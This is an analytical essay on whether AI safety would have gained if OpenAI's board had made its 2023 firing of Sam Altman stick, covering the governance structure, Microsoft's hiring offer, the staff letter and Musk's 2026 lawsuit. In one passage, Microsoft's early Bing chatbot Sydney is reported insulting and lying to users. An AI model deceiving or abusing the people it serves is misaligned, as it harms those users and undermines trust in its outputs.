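# Would AI safety have been better served if the OpenAI board's 2023 firing of Sam Altman had held?

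## The firing, its reversal, and what it would mean for it to have held

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of the charity that controlled it fired its chief executive and co-founder, Sam Altman. Five days later Altman had the job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out were leaving the board. The episode matters to AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because the directors had a duty to humanity rather than to shareholders, and they failed even though they used their strongest power. People still disagree about whether the world would be safer if the firing had held, and much of the disagreement is about what that outcome would have looked like.

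### How the charity controlled the company

A group that included Altman and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit lab to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. Training ever larger models soon cost more than a charity could raise, so in 2019 OpenAI created a business under the charity. The business could pay investors a return up to a fixed cap, and anything above the cap would go to the charity. OpenAI said at the time that its legal documents left the charity in control. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

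Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and more than $12 billion afterwards, but got no seat on the board. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, a post on a Columbia Law School blog, quotes the agreement for the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its stake as advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". Confino (2023) reported in Fortune during the crisis that Microsoft had no power to tell the lab what to do. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting.

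This nonprofit board had six members in November 2023. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier that year and nobody had replaced them, so four votes were enough to remove Altman. Toner and McCauley had ties to organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good, and part of which prioritises catastrophic risk from AI.

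The board could dismiss a chief executive but could not make anyone work for the next one. OpenAI had about 770 employees, many with equity whose value depended on the company carrying on much as before, and a share sale then in preparation valued it at $86 billion. Its models ran on Microsoft's computers. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board* argued on the Monday of the crisis that OpenAI's constant need for new money also gave Microsoft power over it that the legal documents did not mention.

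That hold was visible well before 2023. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents from Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, including testimony from Mira Murati, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer. Murati wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people inside the company cited most often that year was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told staff they needed to reach it to justify Microsoft's next investment.

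Microsoft's one formal power came from investors' approval rights over "Major Decisions", which an internal OpenAI memo of June 2019 described as including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. Approval needed a majority of the investors by money contributed, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. So the directors could fire Altman without asking Microsoft, but they probably could not have merged OpenAI with another company over Microsoft's objection.

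### 17 to 22 November 2023

OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had fired Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in doing their job. The account below of the other events comes mostly from court documents that GeekWire collected, with times in Pacific Time.

- Thursday 16 November: the directors told Murati that they would dismiss Altman the next day and make her interim chief executive.
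- Friday 17 November: Murati phoned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon. The announcement went out at once. The board also removed Brockman as a director. By night Brockman had resigned from the company, as had Jakub Pachocki, its head of research.
- Saturday 18 November: the board began discussing Altman's return. That evening Nadella sent Altman the plan for Microsoft RAI Inc., a new subsidiary ready to employ him and anyone who followed him.
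- Sunday 19 November: the talks failed. The directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and Brockman.
- Monday 20 November: most of the staff signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the removal on Friday, signed it too.
- Tuesday 21 November: Altman, Shear and the remaining directors negotiated over a new board, and Microsoft's executives gave Altman their views on candidates by text message. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return.
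- Wednesday 22 November: Altman was chief executive again, under an initial board of D'Angelo and two newcomers, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

The directors had given their chosen successor less than a day to prepare, told their largest investor almost nothing, and offered the staff no example of what Altman had been less than candid about. People who would otherwise have waited for an explanation had to choose a side over a weekend, when only Altman's side had a plan.

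### What "held" could mean

The firing would have held if Altman had not returned as OpenAI's chief executive, whatever else happened to the company. This definition deliberately covers both a calm OpenAI under a new leader and an OpenAI with a board, a charter and almost no employees. These outcomes would have had very different implications for safety, and each would have followed from a different small change to the events of that weekend.

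| What changes | What that does | Likeliest outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murati backs the decision in public | Staff hear a reason to stay from an executive they know | OpenAI carries on under a new chief executive |
| Microsoft makes no offer | Staff who want to go have no single employer ready to take them all | OpenAI breaks up among rivals, or merges with Anthropic |
| The directors refuse to yield after the staff letter | Microsoft's offer stays open and the staff take it | Altman and most of the staff move to Microsoft |

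The scenario in the last row is the easiest to imagine. By Monday, Microsoft had made its offer and the staff had signed their letter. Once Sutskever had changed sides, the outcome depended on D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. If they had held out for another few days, the staff would have had to carry out their threat to quit or drop it.

Murati's case requires a bigger change, because she would have had to act against her own view of events. When Altman texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026). By Sunday she was trying to bring him back.

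The middle row is the least certain. Nadella later testified that the worst outcome for Microsoft would have been for OpenAI's people to leave for its competitors, so he at least thought this possible. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, was one obvious destination, and OpenAI's directors approached it that weekend about a merger. But California Insider reported Toner's testimony that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" for the directors. If that is right, the staff's threat to leave would have been weaker without the offer, and the directors might have stood firm, with OpenAI carrying on under Shear. Nobody can say with much confidence which outcome was more likely.

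### Better than what?

A successful removal can be compared with two alternatives. One is what happened, the failed firing, in which the board removed Altman on 17 November 2023 and he was reinstated five days later. The other is the never-fired comparison, a world in which the board did not try to remove him that month.

The right comparison for a firing that held depends on which decision the directors faced. On Thursday 16 November, they could still have done nothing, so the comparison is with never having tried. By Monday 20 November, they had already fired Altman and had to decide whether to give in, so the comparison is with the failed firing.

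The failed firing may have done harm of its own. Understanding AI predicted on 20 November that Altman would end the week more powerful than he began it, whether he stayed at Microsoft or returned to OpenAI. If that was correct, a firing that held could easily look better than what happened, simply because what happened was bad. It could still be worse than leaving the old board in place, with its power to dismiss the chief executive unused and still feared. Anyone who says that the firing should have held, and means that the directors were right to act, has to show that it would have been better than both alternatives.

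The scenario in which Altman was never fired is also harder to describe, because the board of early November 2023 might not have lasted. It had three empty seats, and new members could have shifted it towards Altman or against him. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Sutskever testified he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. The clash might only have been delayed, perhaps until the board was better prepared.

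Even if the firing had held, the charity's position might have changed much as it did in 2025, because the need for capital that drove that year's recapitalisation existed before the firing. In the recapitalisation, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside profit. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake. OpenAI says the Foundation still controls the business.

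### Five tests of whether it served safety

"Safer" is too vague to settle anything, so it helps to ask about five separate things.

The most concrete of these is review before release, meaning that someone with the authority to block a new model examines it before the public gets it. In 2023 that job belonged to the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft. The safety board was new, and Toner said in her deposition that its methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The nonprofit board had even less control over releases. Toner and McCauley testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. Altman responded that the product was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

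Resources for safety research are people, computing power and the freedom to publish. OpenAI had set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and a change in leadership could have increased or reduced that team's resources.

Arguments about the firing most often go wrong on the pace of development, because slowing one company does not necessarily slow the field. Understanding AI argued within days that OpenAI could not keep hundreds of leading researchers or spend billions on new models unless it sold products aggressively. It concluded that a cautious OpenAI would shrink and that power over AI would pass to Microsoft and Google, which might care less about safety than OpenAI had under Altman. This objection is strong if the researchers would carry on elsewhere, but weaker if breaking up the team would set their work back a year or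 if a slowdown at the leading company would ease the pressure on its competitors to move fast.

A company is accountable to outsiders if someone who does not profit from it can find out what it is doing and make it stop. The nonprofit board was meant to be that check, and regulators, courts and independent testers are others. Moving the work to Microsoft would have put it under a large listed company with long experience of regulators, but its directors would have had no duty to OpenAI's mission.

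If the firing had held, its effects outside OpenAI would have come through the precedent it set for other frontier labs, the companies building the most capable AI models. Their founders and investors were watching what happened when a mission-minded board used its power. They would have drawn a quite different lesson if OpenAI had kept working than if its staff had left.

These tests can conflict. A collapse of OpenAI might have slowed development for a while but also ended the Deployment Safety Board. There is no agreed way to combine the results, and a reader who thinks advanced AI is close and very dangerous will give the pace of development far more weight than one who worries mainly about careless product launches.

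### The lawsuit and its evidence

Most of what the public knows about that weekend comes from Musk's 2024 lawsuit, which accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a money-making business. Microsoft was also a defendant. Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started a rival company, xAI, in 2023. Two claims went to trial, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to Michigan Public's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Musk wanted up to $150 billion paid to the charity, the for-profit business unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts. Had Musk won everything, a judge would have ordered Altman's removal, which the board had failed to make permanent in 2023.

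On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* adds that the jurors never reached the question of whether Microsoft had aided a breach. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

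The verdict therefore supports neither side of the argument about the firing. A ruling on the merits would have given little support either, because the claims concerned what OpenAI owed its donors, and Gonzalez Rogers had kept the question of whether AI threatens humanity's survival out of the trial. No one asked the jury whether the directors were wise to fire Altman or should have refused to reinstate him.

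The case did produce sworn testimony and private messages, but each has a weakness. Nearly every witness had something at stake. Altman and Microsoft were defendants, Toner and McCauley were explaining a decision that had led to the loss of their board seats, and Sutskever and Murati have since started AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner, Sutskever and Murati to attack Altman's honesty. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* judged that neither side had offered a reassuring account of how to govern AI.

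The messages are better evidence of what people did, because they were written before anyone knew how the weekend would end. But GeekWire cautions that the exhibits are a partial record, chosen to support Musk's case. The published versions also black out some names, including those of candidates Microsoft's executives rejected for the new board.

Where the messages and the testimony conflict, the messages deserve more trust. Nadella testified that he had wanted to help OpenAI's board "get control of their own employees", but on the Saturday evening he sent Altman the plan for a company that could hire those employees away, and on the Tuesday he told Altman which proposed directors he would not accept. Testimony that weakens the witness's own case, such as Toner's remark that the safety board was improving while Altman was in charge, also deserves more trust than usual.

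Witnesses' statements about choices they never had to make are the least reliable evidence. Toner's statement that Microsoft's offer changed the directors' thinking is plausible and fits the order of events, but she made it more than two years later, when explaining why she and her colleagues gave way.

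## If Altman and most of the staff had moved to Microsoft

People who think the directors were right to give in usually argue that otherwise the researchers who built GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would soon have been doing the same work at Microsoft, under Altman and with no charity overseeing them. This argument depends on most of the staff going and on Microsoft being a worse place for the work than OpenAI. There is decent evidence that most would have left. Whether Microsoft would have been worse is less clear than the board's critics tend to assume.

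### Microsoft's preparations

Microsoft's first public response, on the Friday, was calm. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, Nadella (2023) wrote that Microsoft had a long-term agreement with full access to everything it needed from OpenAI, and that Microsoft remained committed to Murati and her team. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, published in the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, read the statement as a thinly veiled threat that Microsoft could manage without OpenAI.

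By the next evening Microsoft had a plan to hire OpenAI's people. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 on Saturday morning that he had "one idea", and at 8:25 p.m. he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer, about a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"). Smith's lawyers had finished the legal work and would file the papers when Washington state's company registration office opened on Monday. Microsoft would then fund the subsidiary and support Altman however he needed, to which Altman replied "kk".

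In a deposition that GeekWire reviewed, Nadella confirmed Microsoft's estimate that it would cost roughly $25 billion to match the staff's pay and unvested equity (shares OpenAI had promised them but they had not yet earned). That is nearly twice the $13 billion Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019. It averages more than $30 million for each of about 770 employees, though long-serving researchers would presumably have received far more than recent hires.

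At 11:53 p.m. on Sunday, after the talks about Altman's return had failed, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new advanced AI research team at Microsoft. Altman would be the group's chief executive, with the kind of independence Microsoft had given GitHub, LinkedIn and the game studio Mojang after buying them. In On With Kara Swisher (2023), a podcast interview recorded on the Monday, Nadella said that anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join could.

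Nadella explained the offer under oath in May 2026. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that he did not want Altman's group to start a separate company or recruiters to hire away the employees one by one. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud* adds that he wanted to keep them away from Google and Musk's xAI. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was also trying to recruit OpenAI's staff.

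These commercial reasons are believable. Nadella also testified that he was responsible to Microsoft's shareholders and wanted to fight for the investment (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into its main products and would have been in trouble if a competitor had hired the people who made them. Nadella told Swisher that the directors had not raised any safety concerns about Altman with him.

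### The staff letter

The staff's letter to the board had over 500 signatures on Monday morning (Shontell, 2023, *The OpenAI saga is far from over*). By that evening, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed it, including Murati and Sutskever.

The signatories wrote that the directors were incapable of overseeing OpenAI and that they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary. They said they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd, a former congressman who had sat on OpenAI's board until earlier that year, as the new directors. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quoted their statement that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. They also accused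 the directors of telling OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

The staff letter was mainly a way to get Altman back. It said the signatories "may choose" to leave, which left them free to stay, and most of it was about who should run OpenAI. Shontell understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped to draft it. Those investors had nothing to gain from a move to Microsoft, because Khosla Ventures, Sequoia and Thrive Capital had put hundreds of millions of dollars into an OpenAI led by Altman and could not invest in a team inside Microsoft.

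The directors still had to decide whether to believe the staff's threat to leave. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the threats and gave Altman much more leverage to demand his job back, according to Luciano-Adams. Without the offer, each employee would have had to find a new job alone or wait for Altman to raise money for a start-up.

Toner also testified that the offer had changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission. The remark about destroying the company was less absurd than it sounded to the staff, because OpenAI's charter committed the charity to benefiting humanity and did not oblige the directors to keep the company alive at any cost. If they believed that OpenAI under Altman was dangerous, they could in principle have preferred no OpenAI at all. But destroying the company would have helped only if the dangerous work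 stopped or slowed down as a result, and with Microsoft ready to employ everyone, that work could have continued there.

Sutskever gave a different reason for changing sides. He testified that he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called his reversal "a Hail Mary", Piedmont Exedra reported. His report on Altman to the other directors had alleged "a consistent pattern of lying", and he did not say the allegation was wrong when he explained his reversal.

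### How many would have gone

Some staff had already left, including Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who had both been important to GPT-4 and its planned successor. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would quit. On Saturday night most of the staff declared their support for the two men on social media, partly out of personal loyalty and partly out of anger at directors who would not explain themselves.

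Employees also had a financial reason to follow Altman. Investors led by Thrive Capital had offered to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the offer was due to close in early December. Patel and Nishball estimated that key employees each had holdings worth more than $10 million. Shontell thought the sale was almost certain to fall through without Altman. If so, employees who stayed at OpenAI out of caution would have held shares that nobody was offering to buy.

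The main evidence against a mass move is a Business Insider report of December 2023, based on interviews with current and former employees. One said nobody had wanted to work at Microsoft, which they regarded as the slowest of the big technology companies, according to Wccftech. Some employees felt pressured to sign the letter. Microsoft had promised only verbally to match their pay, and at least one person doubted that this would have made up for the lost equity. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) also describes the staff's reluctance. Best of AI summarises the threat as largely a bluff, and adds that Microsoft's own employees, who had been through layoffs and a salary freeze, were angry about the offer.

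These retellings should count as a single piece of evidence, since they all come from the same interviews. The employees were also speaking after Altman had returned, when they had nothing to lose by calling the threat a bluff. Still, many of them quite plausibly disliked the idea of moving to Microsoft, and the text of the letter fits the view that they mostly wanted their old company back.

If the firing had held, the staff could not have gone on working at OpenAI under Altman. They would have had to choose between Microsoft and an OpenAI under Shear, with no share sale, fewer colleagues and a chief executive who had publicly said that AI progress should slow down significantly. Even people who disliked Microsoft might have preferred it. Employees who doubted Microsoft's promise did not know about its $25 billion estimate. The estimate did not commit Microsoft to anything, but it shows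 that the company had worked out what keeping the promise would cost. Formal offers would probably have followed within days.

Fewer people would therefore have gone to Microsoft than the letter implied, but still too many for OpenAI to recover. At most about 70 employees had still not signed by Monday evening. Some signatories would have gone to rival labs, and others would have decided to stay once their friends had left and the pressure had eased. A reasonable guess is that half to two thirds of the company, or roughly 400 to 500 people, would have joined Microsoft within a few months. Patel and Nishball also expected hundreds of technical staff to go. The guess could be wrong by a hundred or more either way, but even a smaller group could have restarted the work, because the people most loyal to Altman and Brockman included several who had led the training of OpenAI's largest models.

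Altman also might not have stayed at Microsoft. On the Tuesday he was still bargaining for his old job and told Microsoft's executives that he wanted to "save this". If he had tired of Microsoft after a few months and left to start a company, part of the team would have gone with him.

### What the new team could have used

How much time Altman's team would have lost by moving depends mainly on Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. Stratechery's *OpenAI's Misalignment and Microsoft's Gain* described a perpetual licence to all of it short of artificial general intelligence, including source code and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves). Citing three people familiar with the deal, the New York Times' *How Microsoft's Satya Nadella Kept the 'Best Bromance in Tech' Alive* (2023) reported that Microsoft held its own copies of the code and weights.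 It concluded that Nadella could rebuild OpenAI inside Microsoft without losing much time or money.

Nadella was at least as confident. He told Swisher that Microsoft had the people, computing power and data to carry on the work itself if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow. He added that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". When Musk's lawyer asked him about this remark in court, Nadella said he had been talking about the technology. According to GeekWire, he also testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI" and had given up computing resources that its own AI teams could have used.

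Each version suited his purpose at the time, which was to calm customers in November 2023 and to defend Microsoft in 2026 against the charge that it had captured a charity. The truth is probably in between. Only a few teams at Microsoft could see the code and weights, according to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report relayed by Lokmat Times, so most of the company had never worked with them. But Microsoft had the right to place 20 employees inside OpenAI, so some of its engineers knew how the lab worked.

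Patel and Nishball made the most careful estimate of the delay. They were sure of Microsoft's right to the weights of GPT-4, but not of its right to the data and code that OpenAI had used to train it. The weights, data and code were all stored on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. If the new team could use all of them, they could start almost exactly where they had left off. If not, Patel and Nishball expected a delay of four to six months. A start-up would have taken more than a year, mostly because it could not have obtained enough chips.

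A team at Microsoft would have had enough chips. Patel and Nishball estimated that Microsoft would buy more than 400,000 AI processors for itself in 2024, and that it was preparing an Arizona site with over 75,000 processors for OpenAI's next training runs. They thought Microsoft could redirect much of this capacity to the new team, since it had planned to give OpenAI more than their contract required. Kahn (2023), in *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, pointed out that OpenAI ran entirely on Microsoft's data centres, could not easily move elsewhere, and had received only a fraction of the money Microsoft had promised. For both computing power and money, Shear's OpenAI would have depended on the company that had just hired its staff.

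The move would probably have delayed the team by three to nine months, allowing for job offers, contracts and some legal argument about the training code.

One limit on Microsoft's rights looks important for safety. Before 2025, if OpenAI's board had declared that the company had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft would have lost access to later models. Accounts differ on when Microsoft gained rights to technology beyond that point. Piedmont Exedra reports that it did so in the 2025 recapitalisation, while according to Luciano-Adams, Musk's lawyer told the court that the 2023 agreement had already included those rights. Stratechery understood that an older agreement had also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI on its own, and that the companies had since removed that restriction.

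On any of these readings, the clause would have been of little use after a mass move. It limited what Microsoft could take from OpenAI, so it would not have covered a model that Altman's team trained at Microsoft. The directors would have kept their power to declare that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, but OpenAI would have had few people left to build such a system.

### Safeguards at OpenAI and at Microsoft

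The formal differences between the two companies were large.

| Safeguard | OpenAI in November 2023 | The new team at Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directors' main duty | The charity's mission, ahead of profit | Microsoft's shareholders |
| Who could dismiss Altman | A majority of the nonprofit board | Nadella |
| Limit on investors' returns | A very high cap | None |
| Review before release | The Deployment Safety Board, shared with Microsoft | Microsoft's own staff |

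The most unusual item was the duty to the mission, which OpenAI's operating agreement put above any obligation to make a profit. The agreement also warned that the company might never make one. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI asked all investors to accept that the charter "always comes first". Nadella had no such duty. His directors could have fired him for neglecting Microsoft's profits but not for neglecting OpenAI's charter.

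The cap on returns was a much weaker safeguard. Early investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and later investors somewhat less. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, wrote to Nadella that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she doubted it was "terribly constraining". A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested, with the target to grow by 20% a year from 2025. A limit that high would not have changed how anyone built or released a model for many years, so losing it would have made little difference to safety.

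Losing the joint review before release would have mattered more. Microsoft (2023) described the Deployment Safety Board's process in its response to the UK's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release. Microsoft wrote that the process began in 2021 and that the companies had used it for GPT-4.

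Microsoft's conduct gives reason to doubt how firmly it followed the process. In November 2022, months before Microsoft launched its new Bing chatbot, a user in India posted on the company's support forum that a chatbot named Sydney had replied "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the exchange was authentic, but the replies resembled those other users received after the launch, and Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new product. Former OpenAI insiders have since said that the test in India used an early version of GPT-4 and that Microsoft ran it without first getting the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Microsoft did not disclose the test at first, and Semafor contrasted this with the company's published principle of transparency.

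According to Business Today (2023), OpenAI also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing, but Microsoft went ahead. After the February 2023 launch, the chatbot insulted and lied to users, and Microsoft had to restrict its replies. The episode did little lasting damage, but it shows that Microsoft was willing to overrule safety concerns to get a product out early.

Altman's record on the same review is also poor. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, recounts that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety body had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. So Altman, who would have run the new team, and Nadella, who would have been above him, each led a company with a reported lapse in this process. Under the joint arrangement, someone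 at OpenAI could at least object to Microsoft's actions, and the nonprofit board could in principle find out. Inside Microsoft, the reviewers and the people under review would all have worked for Nadella.

Microsoft had an internal system for such reviews. Its Office of Responsible AI had published detailed rules in 2022, and Semafor described the company as historically a leader in the field. According to Microsoft's later *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, published through the OECD, the office sets and updates restrictions on certain uses of AI, and teams must notify it of any "sensitive use" that could affect people's physical safety, rights or life chances. In February 2025 Microsoft added a framework that commits it to checking whether its most capable models could act with advanced autonomy or help with weapons of mass destruction or offensive cyberattacks.

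These rules are serious, and a team under Altman would have had to work within them. But Microsoft writes them and can change them. They were also designed largely for products, to address the harm people might suffer when a customer uses a system in a hospital or a bank. Altman's team would have been training the most capable models in the world, and Microsoft's 2022 rules gave much less guidance on that. Microsoft published its framework for the most capable models only after such frameworks had become common among frontier labs, though it might well have written one sooner if it had employed OpenAI's researchers.

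Safety research might have fared better or worse at Microsoft than it did at OpenAI. Nadella told Swisher that he wanted to keep doing "real alignment research", meaning work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and Microsoft could easily have afforded it. Its public offer promised resources for the new team's success but did not mention safety. Patel and Nishball expected Microsoft to tie much of the new team's pay to results, which would have encouraged the team to work faster. Sutskever had signed the letter, and he led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which he later told the court was doing the most important work for the long term. He might have moved to Microsoft and kept that team together, or he might have left within months, as he left OpenAI. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, so Microsoft would not have needed to do much to match what OpenAI did.

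### The months the move would have cost

People who think the firing should have held sometimes count the disruption as an advantage. If the most advanced lab had lost half a year, safety researchers and governments would have had six more months to prepare. That would have been a benefit, and the estimates above make a delay of that length plausible.

It would have been a one-off gain, though, and the move would also have created pressure to develop AI faster. The team would have had Microsoft's budget behind it and would no longer have had to share its results with a charity. On the night of the offer, Nadella told Altman that he looked forward to the new group "setting a new pace for innovation". Stratechery expected shareholders to press Google, whose Gemini model was late, to take more risks, and doubted that Anthropic could last as an independent company against Microsoft's money.

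Shear's wish to go slower would have had little effect, because OpenAI would have lost most of its researchers. Most likely, one lab would have progressed more slowly in 2024, and then Microsoft and Google would have competed harder. Whether that would have been a net gain depends on how much use anyone would have made of the extra months. In November 2023, few governments had much under way that they could have finished with another six months.

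### Whether Microsoft would have been easier to hold to account

A second reply is that a large listed company is easier to regulate than a start-up with a strange legal structure. Microsoft publishes audited accounts, has dealt with competition authorities for decades, and has much to lose if a product causes a scandal. Stratechery argued that answering to shareholders restrains an executive's more "messianic impulses", and had worried that Altman, who held no equity in OpenAI, lacked that restraint.

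According to The New York Times, Microsoft had kept its stake in OpenAI just under half partly because it feared that a majority would draw the attention of competition authorities. Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, thought that hiring the whole staff would have been "a merger of sorts" and would have alarmed regulators. Stratechery, by contrast, wrote that Microsoft had in effect acquired OpenAI for nothing and with no risk of an antitrust suit. Meyer's view seems safer, since regulators look at a deal's effect on competition as well as its legal form.

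Competition authorities ask whether a deal hurts rivals and customers. In 2023 no American regulator could have stopped a company from releasing a model on the grounds that it was unsafe. A large company can also hide a research programme more easily than a start-up can, because outsiders see only company-wide totals. When Swisher asked how much Microsoft would spend on Altman's team, Nadella replied that the beauty of anything inside Microsoft was that he did not have to talk to her about it.

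American state attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI's unusual structure gave them a power over its business that they did not have over Microsoft's. Because a charity owned the business, the 2025 recapitalisation could not go through until the attorneys general of California and Delaware were satisfied, and California's obtained a signed agreement with conditions about the charity's control. If the researchers had moved to Microsoft, the attorneys general would have kept their authority over OpenAI's charity but would have had no comparable say over the lab where the researchers now worked.

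### Whether the safeguards were worth keeping

The most serious reply is that the directors had little left to protect. They used their strongest power once, and it failed within days. Kahn argued that OpenAI in effect handed over control in 2019, when it turned to a single company for its money and computers, even though no governance document recorded this. Stratechery judged that the board had "no leverage". If that is right, a move to Microsoft would only have exposed the board's existing lack of control.

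The weekend after Altman's firing is good evidence that a board cannot win with only its legal powers, but weaker evidence that those powers were worthless. Part of the failure was the directors' poor preparation, and a better-prepared board might have kept enough people to carry on.

Microsoft did not treat the OpenAI board's powers as worthless. Nadella told Swisher that Microsoft would never again let itself be surprised in this way, and he then took part in vetting OpenAI's new directors. In the 2025 negotiations, Microsoft agreed to terms that moved the decision about whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence from OpenAI's board to an independent panel. Microsoft's rights to the technology now run to 2032 whatever the panel decides. It probably would not have spent time negotiating over the board's power if that power could not have hurt it.

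How much a move to Microsoft would have lost depends on what it is compared with. If the board had never fired Altman, it would still have had its duty to the nonprofit's mission, its say over artificial general intelligence and its power to dismiss him, at least for a time. The move would have made all three useless in practice, in exchange for a delay of some months. Anyone who thinks the directors were right to act has to accept that this was one of the likelier results.

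A move to Microsoft now compares more favourably with Altman's actual return to OpenAI, because OpenAI's safeguards have since become much weaker. The recapitalisation removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, and Microsoft now owns a slightly larger share of the business than the charity does. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published about a year after the recapitalisation, counted 11 directors on the OpenAI Foundation's board, nine of whom also sat on the board of the business. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 to meet one of California's conditions. Microsoft has no equivalent of these two seats, though it is hard to say how much Kolter and Christiano could do in a dispute with the other nine directors.

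## If OpenAI had carried on under a new chief executive

The directors hoped that Altman would leave, most of the staff would stay and the charity would go on controlling a working company. People who defend the firing usually have this outcome in mind. That outcome required most employees to accept the decision, or at least to wait for an explanation. It would have helped safety only if the next chief executive had run OpenAI differently.

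### What the directors needed from Murati

Murati had probably done more than anyone except Sutskever to bring about the firing. In September 2022 she gave Altman a written list of complaints about "constant panic" and shifting priorities, as Field reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (2026). A year later she passed screenshots to Sutskever, who used them in a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the independent directors. Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from her.

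Murati repeated the criticisms under oath, in a recorded deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "not always" when asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023, and agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes her worry that Altman would tell one person one thing "and completely the opposite to another person".

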